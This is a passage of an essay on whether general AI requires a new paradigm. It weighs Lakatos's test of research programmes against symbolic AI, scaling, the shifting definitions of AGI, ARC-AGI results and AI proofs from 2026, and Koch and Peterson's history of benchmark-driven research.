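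A more serious problem is that these are waits for any advance of a certain size, which may not be the one that general AI needs. If the next transformer-sized advance has a 50% chance of being enough, the chance that it arrives within three years and is enough is about 13%, not 25%. In Dhar's history of AI, each new paradigm removed one bottleneck and left another, so a sceptic has some reason to expect that one more will not be enough.

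### More researchers, mostly on the same problem

Alexander considers the objection that researchers make the easy discoveries first, which would make the next paradigm harder to find than the last. He answers that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained them unusually fast, and AI systems will increasingly help with the research. He therefore treats the Lindy figure as an upper bound on the wait.

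But this assumes that the new researchers are looking for new paradigms. Suppose that a field grows tenfold while the share of its researchers who work on alternatives to the main approach falls from a half to a twentieth. The number of people working on alternatives stays the same, and if the problems have become harder, their progress slows. François Chollet thinks the concentration on language models has done damage, and has claimed that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). His figure is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, but it is plausible that concentrating on one approach slows the search for others.

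Alexander's own essay supports part of it. He says the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. If so, much of the growth in AI research shouldn't count towards the search for a replacement, at least until scaling falters. That growth could still help indirectly, because better language models may be useful to the people searching.

### Whether a new paradigm would take over where the old one stopped

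Alexander also argues that switching to a new paradigm may cause no visible delay. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try out proposals they already have "lying around". Progress would then resume from the same point at about the same rate, so the best forecast would be to extend the current trend, even if language models never reach general AI.

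His earlier essay contains both an example of this and a counterexample. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, as a better type replaced each one that reached its limits. Then the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody was willing to pay for the next generation.

AI has had a similar interruption. Neural networks already existed when expert systems disappointed their backers in the 1980s, and back-propagation dates from the same decade, but deep learning didn't take over until 2012. Much of that delay was due to a lack of computation and data, and Alexander has a good reply on this point. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale it up, whereas a laboratory that adopts a new method today already has enormous data centres.

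That advantage is smaller if the new method needs kinds of data that nobody has collected, or different hardware, as some of the possibilities in *From AGI to ASI* would. It also depends on investors continuing to fund the research. A Stanford study convenes a panel of experts every five years, and its latest panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). If language models stopped improving before they earned back their cost, the money for a replacement might disappear just when the laboratories needed it.

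Proposals also vary in how ready they are to use. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) draws on roundtables that a Computing Community Consortium task force held with AI researchers early that year. Such work can identify promising directions, but a laboratory whose models had stopped improving would need something it could train within months.

### Signs of a limit in late 2026

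The Stanford panel thinks scaling is running into limits. In its November 2026 report, it says that developers are short of new, high-quality data and that computation for the largest models costs too much. Constantin reports that the panel expects future gains to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Genewein and colleagues would probably call most of these changes evolutions, so the panel's warning supports the first premise of the sceptic's argument more than the second.

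Part of this change has already happened. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use artificial practice tasks and carefully chosen data, have begun to use as much computation as general pre-training, or more. Performance did not stall. Their examples of recent AI work include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. When one source of improvement became more expensive, developers found another, much as Alexander predicts. But they kept the same kind of network, so this is only weak evidence about how smoothly they could replace it.

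Continual learning is a better test of whether general AI needs a new paradigm. Developers still freeze a model's weights before release, and many are trying to find a way for models to keep learning afterwards. If several more generations of models appear and the problem remains unsolved despite this effort, the case for a new paradigm will be considerably stronger than it was when AAAI ran its survey.

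## Whether the pursuit of general AI is a progressive research programme

Kuhn thought no neutral procedure could settle a contest between paradigms. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed one, which was to ask whether a line of research predicts new facts or only explains its failures after they happen. Critics have used this test to condemn AI research at least twice, in 1992 and in 2026.

### Lakatos's test

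Lakatos judged research programmes rather than single theories. A programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, a few central claims that researchers protect from refutation. The hard core usually yields no predictions by itself. To predict where a planet will be tonight, for example, an astronomer needs both Newton's laws and assumptions about the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies involved. These extra assumptions form the protective belt. When a prediction fails, researchers can infer only that something in the core and belt together is false, so they change the belt and keep the core.

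When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. The encyclopedia entry *Lakatos, Imre* explains that this solved the problem and also gave them something new to look for, and they found Neptune. The entry contrasts this with Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who believed that God created the world in 4004 BC. Gosse's claim that God had created the fossils too removed the conflict with the fossil record but predicted nothing.

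A change to the protective belt is theoretically progressive if the new theory predicts facts that the old one did not, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme that fails on either count is degenerating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a prediction counts as novel only if it follows from neither a rival programme nor conventional wisdom.

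Lakatos at first required a predicted fact to be unknown, but this gave Einstein no credit for explaining a shift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for decades. He later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact also counts if nobody designed the hard core to explain it. This matters for AI because people in the field often present familiar results as confirmed predictions.

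### Dreyfus's verdict on symbolic AI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, called symbolic AI a "degenerating research program". The field had impressive early results, such as Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which by the late 1960s could follow English-like commands to move simulated blocks. Researchers expected to reach real intelligence by extending and combining such "micro-worlds", and Marvin Minsky announced that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. But when researchers tried to write programs that understood children's stories, they found that the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. In 1982 Minsky called AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

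Dreyfus blamed the hard core, the assumption that everyday understanding consists of facts and rules. He argued that much of it is know-how, like a grandmaster's ability to see a good move without working through rules. He also thought adding facts would make things worse, because a program with more facts takes longer to find the relevant one, while people who know more usually find it faster. Douglas Lenat was leading Cyc, a ten-year project to write down common sense, and put its chance of success at 60%. He hoped to solve the search problem by adding knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus replied that this would just give the program more facts to search.

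Dreyfus's verdict against symbolic AI has held up well. Cyc did not lead to general AI, and neural networks displaced symbolic programs in most of the field. Some of his reasons now look weaker. Discussing an example from Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it," Dreyfus argued that people understand "it" partly by imagining how they would feel, and that a system might need feelings and bodily skills to do the same. Language models now interpret such sentences easily without a body.

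Dreyfus was also using a looser test than Lakatos's. He asked whether the methods kept working as researchers tried harder problems, and said little about novel predictions. He left open whether neural networks would pass this test or, like SHRDLU, fail to generalise beyond their early successes.

### The scaling programme and its sceptics

A plausible hard core for today's main approach is that a large neural network, trained on enough data with enough computation, can acquire every ability that general AI needs. The belt then includes assumptions about the network's design, the choice of data, the training method and the timescale. When pre-training became more expensive, developers changed the belt by training models to reason at length. This change was progressive because it implied that models would do better if they used more computation on each answer, and they did.

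The sceptics' hard core is that such networks are sophisticated pattern matchers, and that general intelligence requires something scaling cannot supply. Their protective belt includes proposals for what is missing, such as explicit symbols or a world model, and predictions about which tasks the networks will fail because they lack it.

It isn't always clear which side should get credit for a success. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* quotes Gary Marcus as saying that "pure scaling will not get us to AGI". Developers have since added reasoning, tools and ways of keeping notes. If these are adjustments to the programme's protective belt, their success supports the scaling programme, but a sceptic can reply that they show pure scaling was not enough. A prediction on which the two sides disagree would be a better test. Johnson's account of the San Diego researchers'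 argument includes one. Critics who think language models merely recombine their training data conclude that the models must fail on truly new problems.

### Whether the definition of general AI keeps shrinking

*The AGI Mirage* and its revised version, *AGI definitional chaos and diagnostic* (2026), argue that the pursuit of general AI is degenerating, and that its changing definitions are the main evidence. Longmire, an independent researcher, wrote both posts for LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, and disclosed using AI to help draft them. The site automatically rejected them under its rule against AI-written text, but that has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

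The argument describes four stages:

| Period | Failure or difficulty | Definition or test that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | None named | Human-level intelligence across cognitive tasks, measured by the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation |
| 2020–2023 | Language models passed informal Turing tests but reasoned and planned badly | Google DeepMind's levels of capability |
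| 2024 | Models reached the top of benchmarks, but 70–95% of business projects failed | A harder puzzle test, ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI's definition based on economically valuable work |
| 2025–2026 | None named | Claims that existing systems already qualify |

Longmire accepts the move to levels of capability as progressive because it predicted measurable improvement. Longmire objects to the later changes, arguing that they predicted nothing and made the goal easier to reach.

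The history is more complicated than this. OpenAI's definition comes from its 2018 charter, so it can't have been a response to failures in 2024. In March 2025, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, a harder test that raised the standard. The Turing test was also not the only earlier standard. According to Scientific American, Minsky expected in 1970 that machines would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

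Definitions of AGI also come from different people. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, found that they rest on diverse and incompatible values and assumptions. When several definitions coexist, quoting a strict early one and a lax later one can make it look as if the definition has drifted. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus says that the meaning has been reasonably clear for a long time and that other people keep trying to change it. His own 2023 definition requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's.

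Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, suggests another reason why the disagreements over definitions have become so visible, which is that AI has advanced unevenly. A model can be excellent at mathematics but mediocre at office work, so it meets some definitions and not others. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered.

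Lakatos didn't think that changing a definition was always a bad sign. In his work on mathematics, he examined Euler's rule that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equal two. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it breaks the rule, because 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians can learn something by asking what the rule's proof assumed and making the definition of a polyhedron more precise. But they can also save the rule by counting as polyhedra only the solids that obey it, and then they learn nothing from it. Longmire argues that AGI has been redefined in the second way, and now means whatever current systems can do.

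The main example is Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the Nature article in which the San Diego researchers argued that AGI had arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist. As Johnson reports, the researchers look at three levels of evidence:

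- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 test by other San Diego researchers, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

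They argue that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence does not require the last. They answer the objection that models state falsehoods by saying that people have false memories and biases too. They answer the objection that models have no body by citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that claims of AGI's arrival succeed only by redefining what AGI has historically meant, and that doing well on many separate tasks is not the same as being intelligent. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, published by Tech Policy Press, questions judging intelligence by outputs, because intelligence might be an inner state that allows doubt and discernment.

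Whether Chen and colleagues lowered the standard for general AI depends on which older definition theirs is compared with. They treat the Turing test as only the first level, so their standard is no lower than that test, but they require less reliability than Marcus does. They also classify existing systems without predicting what future ones will do, so their argument can't make the scaling programme either progressive or degenerating.

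Redefining AGI matters when someone has predicted it by a certain date. A company that promises AGI by 2025 and then adopts an easier definition in 2026 has done much the same as Gosse. Greg Brockman's remarks about "the AGI era" at Astra's launch came close to this. Such a change counts against the people who made the promise, but not necessarily against the idea that scaling works.

### Longmire's own predictions

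Longmire thinks the sceptics have a better record than the optimists. Some of them warned in 2021 that language models would write fluently without any grounding in reality, before people widely recognised "hallucination" as a lasting problem. But Longmire also thinks their programme has little substance. "Just pattern matching" describes the failures without explaining them, so a company can't use it to decide which tasks are safe to automate. And a sceptic who never specifies what would count as real intelligence can't be proved wrong, which Chen and colleagues call "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

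Longmire's alternative has a hard core of its own. "Origination" means reaching new ideas through causal contact with the world, and "derivation" means transforming inputs according to learned patterns. General intelligence needs origination, the theory goes, and current AI can only derive, however large it becomes. Longmire draws five predictions from this:

1. Business AI projects will keep failing at high rates, whatever the size of the model.
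2. Performance on deliberately unfamiliar tasks will level off below real generalisation.
3. Training on human approval will not make models well calibrated about what they know.
4. Definitions of AGI will keep getting easier to meet.
5. Models will produce elaborate work with little originality or variety.

All five predictions are marked "corroborated", but mostly on the basis of studies published before the posts. Under Lakatos's original rule, these predictions are not novel. They could count as novel under Zahar's amendment if Longmire did not build the theory to explain those studies, but that is hard for anyone else to check. Some of the predictions are also not distinctive. For example, someone who compares AI with electricity would also expect many business projects to fail at first.

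To Longmire's credit, the posts state what would count against their argument and how likely it is. Longmire gives a 20–25% chance that AI agents will produce a "real surprise" within two years by working autonomously for long periods on new kinds of task. Longmire puts the chance at about 10% that, within five years, an AI of the current type will pass tests of deliberate novelty while revising its model of the environment and producing more varied output as tasks become less familiar. The chance that scaling alone will bring the failure rate of business projects below 30% is put at about 5%.

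### ARC-AGI scores since then

The second prediction relies on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Longmire reports that scores fell from 85% on the first version of the test to about 1% on this one. That was true of the best models when ARC-AGI-2 was new, but the result was soon out of date. In spring 2026, ddxgz described ARC-AGI-2 as almost saturated in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*.

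ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, came out in March 2026, and scores collapsed again. They then rose even faster, as ddxgz's article, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and ARC Prize's *Results* show:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | not listed | 0.4% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
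| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

By November, models from Google and Anthropic had also scored over 97% on ARC-AGI-3. Models did badly on this new kind of puzzle at first, as one could have predicted in March, but within six months their scores had disproved any prediction of a lasting plateau.

Some of the rise came from changes in how ARC Prize ran the test, since the table gives GPT-6's score with its hidden reasoning preserved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 could have done much better with other settings. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use but ruled out software built for the benchmark. GPT-6 still scored 62.7% under the plainer setup, far above any score from the spring, so the settings don't explain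 most of the improvement.

Before launch, ARC Prize predicted that AI would need many more actions than people, even in games the AI eventually solved. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra instead used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline, and ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had failed. ARC Prize had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI.

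These results also bear on Longmire's idea of origination. Astra had to discover each game's rules by acting and watching what happened. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote programs for one maze game, including one that compared its predictions with what it then observed. Longmire lists correcting errors against the outside world as one sign of origination. However, Astra did this in closed games with fixed rules, and its weights did not change. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure another of Longmire's signs, which is that output becomes more varied as tasks become less familiar.

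Success on the older puzzles also does not reliably predict success on the newer ones. In November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Sceptics therefore have reason to expect another drop on the next unfamiliar test, though judging by recent experience, the drop may not last long.

### Mathematical proofs as novel successes

Open problems in mathematics have no known solution, whereas a puzzle designer can only try to make a problem unfamiliar. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

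In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

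Longmire had said that the scaling programme would recover if agents achieved "stable long-horizon autonomy on genuinely novel tasks". The proofs clearly meet the novelty requirement. They are weaker evidence of stable autonomy, since a laboratory can try a problem many times and publish only the success, and Astra's record on ordinary long jobs is mixed. Longmire gave a 20–25% chance of a "real surprise" within two years, and on balance it has probably happened, well inside that period.

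A defender of Longmire's theory could reply that every proof is derivation, because it follows from axioms by fixed rules. But then no theorem could count as original, including those that human mathematicians prove, and the defender would be protecting the theory in the same way that Longmire criticises.

For Lakatos it also matters whether anyone predicted the successes. People had predicted results of this kind, though nobody seems to have said in advance that AI would settle these two conjectures in 2026. In 1958 Simon and Newell forecast that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. This prediction of the symbolic programme failed. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "powerful AI", which could prove unsolved theorems among many other things, might arrive as early as 2026.

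This is a real but partial success for the scaling programme. Amodei was describing a system that would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and theorem proving was one item on a long list. Other forecasts did worse. *The Better AI Gets, the Further We Seem from AGI* (cosmicwit, 2026) lists optimistic dates from the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman's talk of a clear route to AGI in 2025. That year passed without AGI by OpenAI's own definition. The programme's supporters have been better at predicting that models would gain new abilities than at predicting when those abilities would add up to general AI.

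The proofs contradict some sceptics' prediction that language models cannot solve truly new problems. These sceptics could adjust their protective belt by saying that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check each step of a proof, so a system can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. The change would be progressive if it led them to predict continued failure on work that no computer can check, such as managing a project or judging which research question is worth asking. It would be degenerating if they made another exception each time a model succeeded.

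### Limits of the method

Programmes that look degenerate sometimes recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that the attempt to explain differences in IQ between groups by their environments was degenerating, and that the rival hereditary programme was ahead. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large rises in IQ scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Neural networks also recovered after disappearing from AI textbooks.

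Judging a research programme can also take a very long time. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers did not detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, and they were right to accept the theory before then.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend used these cases to pose a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they may continue, calling a programme degenerating gives them no guidance. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists, and that people who stay with a degenerating programme should at least admit its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never fully answered Feyerabend. For AI, this means that a verdict on language models today, good or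 bad, would be weak evidence about what they will be able to do in ten years.

A different objection is that it may be unfair to judge AI laboratories by their predictions, because they are trying to build something. An engineer who builds a working bridge has succeeded even if nobody learned a new fact. This objection has some merit, and it is a reason to use Dreyfus's looser test of whether methods keep working on harder problems. By that test, neural networks have done far better than symbolic AI had after a similar period of enthusiasm.

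Lakatos also had a way of judging work that makes no empirical predictions. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how evidence can partly confirm a scientific theory, and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift, which in extreme cases leaves researchers solving only problems they created themselves. An AI industry that only raised its scores on its own benchmarks would be open to the same criticism. The unit distance conjecture is better evidence of progress because AI researchers did not create the problem. Erdős posed it nine years before anyone proposed the Dartmouth workshop.

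## How the field came to measure progress before it had a theory

Many people expect a science to start with rival schools, the stage where Kuhn's account begins, and then settle on a shared theory. They expect researchers to extend that theory slowly, judging one another's work as they go, and useful technology to follow. After the Second World War, the United States funded research on roughly this basis, letting scientists choose their own problems and expecting technology in return.

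AI researchers worked in roughly this order, theory first, for thirty years, but made their fastest progress after they stopped, so general AI may not have to wait for a theory of intelligence. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Bernard Koch and David Peterson describe how the change came about. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced benchmarks to the field, and read archives and old editorials. They also counted 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018.

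### Organic and formal evaluation

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways a field can decide which work is good. In organic evaluation, nobody is in charge. A few reviewers decide whether to publish a paper, and other researchers then take up its ideas or ignore them. They may care about accuracy, simplicity, novelty and cost, among other things, and can take years to agree. In formal evaluation, someone chooses a measure in advance, usually of one or two qualities, and every piece of work gets a score.

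Most sciences use both the judgment of colleagues and formal evaluation. A microbiologist studying how a bacterium behaves can wait for colleagues to form a view of the work, but if it leads to a treatment, doctors will want a clinical trial with a clear result. Formal evaluation normally comes late, when basic research has produced something to test. In AI, it became the main way to judge progress while researchers still disagreed about what intelligence was.

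### The symbolic era

For its first three decades AI depended heavily on DARPA, the US military's research agency. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programme, believed in funding people rather than projects. In 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million, much of which went to Marvin Minsky. It went on to give similar sums every year to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, the pioneer of expert systems, recalled that when researchers struggled to explain the military value of their work, agency staff wrote the explanation for them. Programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge results, so they looked instead at how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grant holders reacted.

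AI researchers could not settle their disagreements about intelligence. John McCarthy thought its highest form was logical reasoning, while Marvin Minsky thought it would emerge from many limited modules working together. Nobody understood the mind well enough to say who was closer to the truth, and computers were too weak to test either idea on a realistic problem. Researchers therefore demonstrated their programs on puzzles and simulated blocks. Success on these small problems was little evidence that a program would work on larger ones, because the number of possibilities it must consider can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In 1984 McCarthy called for better standards of evaluation in a presidential address to the field's main association, but the AI winter began before the field adopted them.

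### Competitions replace argument

Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for the subject, proposed a competition. Each team's system would transcribe recordings it had not processed before, and the team whose system got the most words right would win the grant. All the teams had to share their methods.

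Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first competition in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics to estimate the most probable words behind a series of sounds. To everyone's surprise, the statistical system won narrowly, and it won easily the next year against more teams. Such models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The results settled the dispute in two years, which argument had failed to do, even though the scoring was crude and gave trivial words as much weight as crucial ones.

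One speech researcher complained that the competitions were like being back in first grade. They spread to computer vision and other areas, and eventually the main conferences almost required a record score for publication.

AI still had theory between the late 1980s and 2012, and it came fairly close to the usual picture of a mature science. Leslie Valiant had shown how to calculate the number of examples and the amount of computation a program needs to learn something with a small error. Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory described how a model's complexity affects how well it handles new cases. In the mid-1990s many researchers adopted support vector machines, which performed well and came with mathematical guarantees. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data got credit for it.

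### ImageNet and what followed

The 2012 ImageNet competition broke this link between theory and success. ImageNet then contained about 1.3 million images, which its academic creators had paid people online to label. The winning network, AlexNet, had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's, although its design was nearly the same as that of LeNet, a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was size. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters.

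A standard result in Valiant's framework shows how far this was from anything the theory could justify. Suppose that a program chooses among *N* possible models and finds one that fits all its training examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, that model's error on new cases is below *ε* if the number of examples *m* satisfies

*m* ≥ (1/*ε*) × (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)).

If each of AlexNet's 60 million parameters takes up 32 bits, the number of ways to set them, *N*, is 2 to the power of 1.92 billion, and ln *N* is about 1.3 billion. To guarantee an error below 10%, the formula requires about 13 billion images, ten thousand times as many as ImageNet had. With fewer images, the formula no longer guarantees that error, though it doesn't predict that the network will fail. A researcher who wanted a guarantee would have chosen a smaller model.

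According to Koch and Peterson's count, papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013 onwards, while the number on each of the other main methods stayed roughly level and so shrank as a share of the fast-growing field. They call the result a monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop, which can be very productive but lack variety. They argue that benchmarks encouraged this, because the safest way to get a record score is to improve the current best system slightly. Money mattered too. In 2022 the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation at least guarantees some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

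Newer studies broadly support the finding that research has narrowed. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics. Work on deep neural networks has risen rapidly since about 2012, and the researchers suggest that deep learning is overshadowing other topics. In their data, journal articles focus more on expert systems and fuzzy logic (an older way of reasoning with vague categories), while conference papers focus more on robotics and deep learning. All 14 of Koch and Peterson's venues are conferences, so their count probably understates how much work continued on older methods.

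*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (November 2026) measures how much the topics of scientific papers differ from one another. Computer science papers have become more alike, while physics and mathematics papers have not. The researchers attribute the change in computer science to the field's focus on deep learning and generative AI. Health and life sciences also seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but much of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases. Part of the change was that papers had come to share a format, which any study that infers topics from wording could mistake for a narrowing of topics.

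Deep learning stands out less for when it took off than for how long it has lasted and how much it has displaced. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) treats sudden take-off as a general feature of topics in AI, and looks for early signs of it to forecast which will take off by 2028.

Koch and Peterson also expect the monoculture to spread to sciences that adopt deep learning. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) offers some support. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics is about 20 percentage points higher among AI-based papers than among other papers. But researchers may be using AI where large datasets already exist, in which case AI would be following existing concentration rather than causing it.

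### Whether giving up autonomy caused the progress

Koch and Peterson make the bolder claim that AI advanced largely because its researchers gave up control of their own agenda. DARPA, and later the technology companies, chose the problems and the measure of success. If this is right, it contradicts the common belief that science needs free exploration to make progress.

The 1987 competition is their best evidence. Hidden Markov models were two decades old and had a poor reputation among experts, but an outside funder's test showed that the experts were wrong. The same researchers probably would not have reached that conclusion as quickly by reviewing one another's papers.

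However, computers and data improved enormously over the same period. Koch and Peterson list weak computers as a reason for the symbolic era's failure, and say that deep learning won because it could use graphics processors and large datasets. Because there is only one history to study, nobody can separate the effect of benchmarks from that of cheaper computation. They also describe a benchmark that did not help. In 2017 social scientists ran a competition to predict how the lives of children in fragile families would turn out, and the machine-learning entries did not succeed.

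Benchmarks also selected among ideas that came from elsewhere. IBM's speech group had been using statistics since the 1970s, and the researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s, partly out of interest in how the brain works, kept going through years when other methods were more fashionable. Speech recognition, the first area to adopt benchmarks, shows what can happen when few researchers persist with unfashionable methods. *Headroom for AI development*, a post on a machine-learning research blog, observes that speech researchers spent decades on hidden Markov models at the expense of other designs, until deep learning overtook them. The competitions identified the best method available in 1987 but gave researchers little reason to look for a better one.

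Formal evaluation also does not require a field to give up its autonomy. Structural biologists set up their own regular competition to predict the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved the task. Academics built ImageNet, and in both cases researchers chose the problem themselves and still had a clear score. The history therefore supports the claim that AI advanced faster once it had a measure its rival schools could not dispute, which is a weaker claim than Koch and Peterson's. Outsiders had to impose that measure at first, but there is little evidence that outside control was useful in itself.

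Speech and image recognition became useful technologies without a theory of hearing or sight. This weakens the usual model, since applications don't always require agreement on theory. Exploratory research did contribute, but mainly by supplying methods that could be tested.

Koch and Peterson's history explains how the monoculture formed, but it ends in 2021 and their count of papers ends in 2018, and they say it is too early to tell how generative AI will change the field. Some of what they describe has already changed. DARPA's rules had required that other researchers be able to learn from the winner. Outside researchers no longer always can, because OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its main models. Benchmarks also stop being useful sooner, as ARC-AGI-3 did within months. François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that scaling had been giving diminishing returns for years,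 and guessed that billion-dollar training runs might be 20% better. Models have improved far more than that since, partly because developers also changed how they train them.

### The alchemy dispute

Researchers argued openly about the missing theory at the NIPS conference in December 2017. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won a prize for a ten-year-old paper on training support vector machines efficiently. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017).

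People heard this as a demand for more mathematics, but Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they mostly wanted better experiments. Researchers had come to use experiments to beat benchmarks, whereas a physicist runs a controlled experiment to find out why something happens. Rahimi and Recht complained that nobody understood why batch normalisation, a widely used step that rescales the numbers inside a network during training, works so well. They also reported that changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers could greatly change the result of training. Another of their examples turned out to be an ordinary software bug, as they admitted, but this rather supports their point that people found it hard to tell a bug from a property of the method.

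In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on complicated ones only when they become important in practice. His examples were the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He thought it was dangerous to insist on theory first. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, he wrote, because training was not guaranteed to find a good solution, even though there was plenty of evidence that the networks worked.

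Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that the problem was teaching. LeCun had developed a feel for what works by running many experiments, but a newcomer could learn only from finished systems that looked like magic. Rahimi argued that simple experiments and simple theorems would let people share what they knew.

The two sides were therefore closer than they sounded. LeCun accepted that the field needed better understanding, and Rahimi and Recht said they did not want it to slow down. They differed more over incentives. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind said, in a Science news article reposted by MindBlog (2018), that a paper is more likely to be published if it reports beating a benchmark than if it explains how the software works. LeCun worried that shifting too much effort from new techniques to understanding would slow innovation.

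LeCun was partly right about neural networks. Support vector machines did benefit from their theoretical guarantees, but weak computers also held neural networks back, and Koch and Peterson add that rival methods were about as accurate. Researchers who cared only about benchmark scores might also have neglected neural networks until 2012.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

The steam engine is LeCun's strongest example. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, 112 years before Carnot's analysis. In Quanta Magazine (2021), the physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf uses the same case to argue that fundamental ideas can grow out of practical tinkering. Fourteen years have passed since AlexNet and about seventy since the Perceptron, so by the steam engine's standard a theory of AI is not late.

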